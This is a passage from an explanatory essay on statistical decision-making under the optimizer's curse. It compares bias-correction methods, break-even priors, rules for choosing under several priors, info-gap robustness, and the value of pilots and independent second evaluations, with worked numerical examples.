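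*Valuing Winners* (Berman and colleagues, May 2026) compares such methods on seven aims. Three concern the value of the chosen option: low average error, low squared error and confidence intervals that contain the truth as often as they should. The next three are the same aims for the value of the best option, and the seventh is low regret. The main simulations had two options, 20 to 100 participants and 20,000 runs per setting. Others imitated the testing platform Optimizely, with 5,700 visitors and up to ten options, 82% of which had no effect. The table gives the gap between the options in SDs of individual outcomes. Cross-fitting means choosing an option on one half of the data and estimating its value on the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the results.

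| Aim | No gap | Gap of 0.2 to 0.5 | Gap of 0.8 | Imitated platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low average error, chosen option | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | No correction | Cross-fitting |
| Low average error, best option | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | No correction | Cross-fitting or shrinkage |
| Low regret | Makes no difference | No correction | No correction | No correction |

On the imitated platform, shrinkage was the recommended method for low squared error, although the bootstrap overtook it as the number of options grew. For confidence intervals, a new method based on empirical likelihood did best. (It tests which values are compatible with the data without assuming a normal distribution.)

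Splitting the data raises regret because only part of it guides the choice. If the true gap between two options equals the standard error of their measured difference in the full data, choosing with half the data instead of all of it raises the chance of picking the worse option from 16% to 24%. Corrections also make an estimate noisier, sometimes so much that a manager can't tell whether the winner beats the current version.

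Someone about to commit to one plan mostly needs an accurate estimate for that plan, which favours cross-fitting or shrinkage. The comparison somewhat disadvantages shrinkage, because its prior was estimated from just two results in the main simulations. An outside prior might do better. None of these methods removes an error that both halves of the data share or that comes from a wrong model, so illusory gains can survive sample splitting.

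### Finding the break-even prior

Often the analyst doesn't need to know τ, only whether it is above or below the value at which the decision changes. Suppose a plan with estimate V competes with an alternative whose corrected value is C. Setting m + α(V − m) equal to C and solving for τ gives

break-even τ = σ√((C − m) / (V − C))

For the novel plan, V is 600, σ is 200 and m is 0, and the familiar plan supplies a C of 200. The break-even τ is 200 × √(200/400), or about 141. The other assumptions move it:

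| Prior mean m | σ = 100 | σ = 200 | σ = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61 | 122 | 245 |
| 0 | 71 | 141 | 283 |
| −100 | 87 | 173 | 346 |

When m is zero, the novel plan wins if real differences between novel plans are more than about 0.71 times as large as the evaluator's typical error. People who can't agree on either number may still agree on whether the ratio is above that threshold.

The idea of running Bayes' rule backwards comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (2021) recounts how Good applied it to experiments on extrasensory perception. Believers and sceptics would never agree on a prior, but Good could calculate what each side would have to believe, and so defend, given the results.

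*A New Standard for the Analysis and Design of Replication Studies* (2018) uses a version that asks how sceptical someone must be to find a result unconvincing. It looks for the prior, centred on zero, at which the 95% interval for the effect just touches zero. In the notation used here, that happens when

τ = σ / √((V / 1.96σ)² − 1)

This is 21 for the familiar plan and 173 for the novel one. To doubt that the familiar plan does any good, a sceptic must believe that such plans hardly differ from doing nothing, whereas much milder scepticism is enough to doubt the novel plan. If a later trial conflicts with the sceptic's prior, the original result stands.

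The break-even value depends on the question. *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* (2025) studies a different question, which is whether the data favour an effect of exactly zero or an effect drawn from the prior. In one example, the data favour a real effect if the prior SD is below 0.99 and no effect if it is above that. A wider prior counts against an effect in this test because it spreads its predictions over many large values that didn't occur. When we estimate a plan's value, a wider prior instead raises the corrected value of a high estimate.

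### Choosing under several priors

Suppose the evidence leaves three priors for novel plans, each with a mean of zero, with SDs of 100, 200 and 300. The novel plan's corrected value is 120, 300 or 415 respectively, and the familiar plan's is 200 under all three. Common decision rules lead to different choices between the two plans.

| Rule | Familiar plan | Novel plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
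| Average value, equal weights | 200 | 278 | Novel |
| Average value, weights updated on the winning estimate alone | 200 | 349 | Novel |
| Average value, weights updated on all forty estimates | 200 | 144 | Familiar |
| Highest worst-case value | 200 | 120 | Familiar |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 215 | 80 | Novel |
| Best under most priors | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Novel |

The second and third rows apply Bayes' rule to the priors. In the second row, the analyst updates only on the plan's estimate of 600, which is most likely under the widest prior, so that prior gets most of the weight. But the plan was the best of forty, and in the third row the analyst updates on all forty estimates, which have a mean of 0 and an SD of 224. A τ of 300 would have produced a much wider spread, so that prior gets almost no weight. When the other estimates are available and σ is reliable, updating on the whole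 pool is the best of the six rules because it uses the most evidence. If σ is in doubt, the analyst needs to average over values of σ as well.

The worst-case rule suits decisions where a bad outcome would be intolerable, but it lets whoever proposes the most pessimistic prior determine the choice. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, object that such rules ignore the moderate possibilities. The same objection applies to the Hurwicz rule, which takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases. Here it favours the novel plan when the best case gets more than 27% of the weight.

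Mogensen and Thorstad are more sympathetic to robust satisficing, which looks for an option that does well enough under a wide range of assumptions. Analysts at the research organisation RAND developed a form of it for policy problems where people can't agree on probabilities. One such study compared carbon taxes, technology subsidies and a mix of the two under 1,611 combinations of assumptions, looking for a policy that never fell far short of the best one. If a plan must be worth at least 150, the familiar plan passes under all three priors and the novel plan under two. If it must be worth at least 250, only the novel plan passes under any of them.

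The result of counting priors depends on how they are weighted. The novel plan is better under 63% of them if every τ from 50 to 300 gets equal weight, but under only 42% if equal proportional changes in τ get equal weight. A rule meant to avoid choosing between priors therefore contains an implicit prior over priors. Mogensen and Thorstad take this worry seriously but think it may have an answer.

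Requiring a plan to look good under most priors also introduces selection bias. Each of the three priors gives a higher corrected value to a plan with a higher estimate, so overestimating a plan helps it under all of them. A novel plan beats the familiar one under at least two of them if its estimate is above 400. If τ is 100, there is a 78% chance that at least one of forty novel plans passes this test, and those that pass are worth only 98 on average. Adding more candidates makes it almost certain that at least one will pass.

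Ben-Haim avoids priors altogether with info-gap analysis. The analyst sets a minimum acceptable value G and gives each plan an error scale s, then asks how many multiples of s the true value could fall below the estimate before the plan failed the requirement. This is the plan's robustness:

robustness = (V − G) / s

Using each plan's σ as s gives:

| Required value G | Familiar plan | Novel plan |
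|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 133 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The familiar plan is more robust if the requirement is below 133, and the novel plan is more robust if it is above. This comparison is useful, but the formula starts from the raw estimate, which the optimizer's curse has inflated most for the novel plan. Ben-Haim's later lecture slides, *The optimizer's curse*, state that under fairly general conditions the most robust option is also the most likely to meet the requirement. Those conditions can fail for a chosen plan. At a requirement of 200, the novel plan is twice as robust as the familiar plan, but with τ at 100 it has a 19% chance of meeting the requirement, compared with 50% for the familiar plan.

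### Pilots and second evaluations

At some point, it is better to learn more about the plan than to keep arguing about the prior. Suppose that, given the evidence so far, the analyst thinks τ is equally likely to be 100 or 200. The novel plan is then worth 120 or 300, an average of 210, which narrowly beats the familiar plan's 200. The table gives the average value of the plan the analyst chooses after various further steps, before subtracting the cost of those steps.

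| Further step | Value of the chosen plan | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 210 | 0 |
| Second evaluation by a similar language model | 227 | 17 |
| Debate that identifies the right prior three times in four | 228 | 18 |
| Second, independent evaluation with an error SD of 200 | 240 | 30 |
| Debate that settles the prior with certainty | 250 | 40 |
| Pilot with an error SD of 50 | 262 | 52 |

The pilot is worth more than knowing τ exactly, because it measures this plan, while τ describes only the class. The pilot is worth running if it costs less than 52, in the same units as the plan's value. Matching it would take sixteen independent evaluations, each with an error SD of 200.

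The second evaluation has to be truly independent. The lower figure for a similar model assumes an error correlation of 0.56, as Hossain and colleagues found for leading models choosing between responses. If the errors of two equally accurate evaluators have a correlation of ρ, the second score carries as much information as an independent one with an error SD of

σ√((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ))

which is 377 here. Asking people who use a different method and haven't seen the first score is usually a better use of money.

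Debating the prior is worthwhile when it takes little time or money and the plausible values fall on both sides of the break-even point. It can be worth more than the table shows if the answer will guide many later decisions, since a pilot mostly informs only one.

These figures assume that the organisation can stop the pilot without lasting harm and that the pilot measures the value that matters. If the difference between a three-month trial's results and the long-run value has an SD of 300, the trial's total error has an SD of 304, and the analyst learns less from it than from a second independent evaluation.

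Some plans have no useful pilot. A plan to release an organism that spreads by itself can't be tried in one district and then withdrawn. A reform that works only if everyone joins, such as a new national currency, may fail in a small trial and succeed at full scale, or the reverse. Other plans take decades to show results. The organisation may still be able to test part of a plan, such as whether the organism survives in a sealed laboratory, but such a test doesn't measure interactions with the outside world.

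For these plans, the analyst must rely on independent evaluations and the break-even calculation, and should consider the chance of harm as well as the average. In the example with τ equally likely to be 100 or 200, the novel plan has about a 5% chance of being worse than doing nothing, while the familiar plan has almost none. If the novel plan is irreversible, choosing the familiar one avoids that risk and gives up only 10 in expected value. The case for the novel plan would be much stronger if its corrected value were well above 200 under every prior consistent with the evidence.
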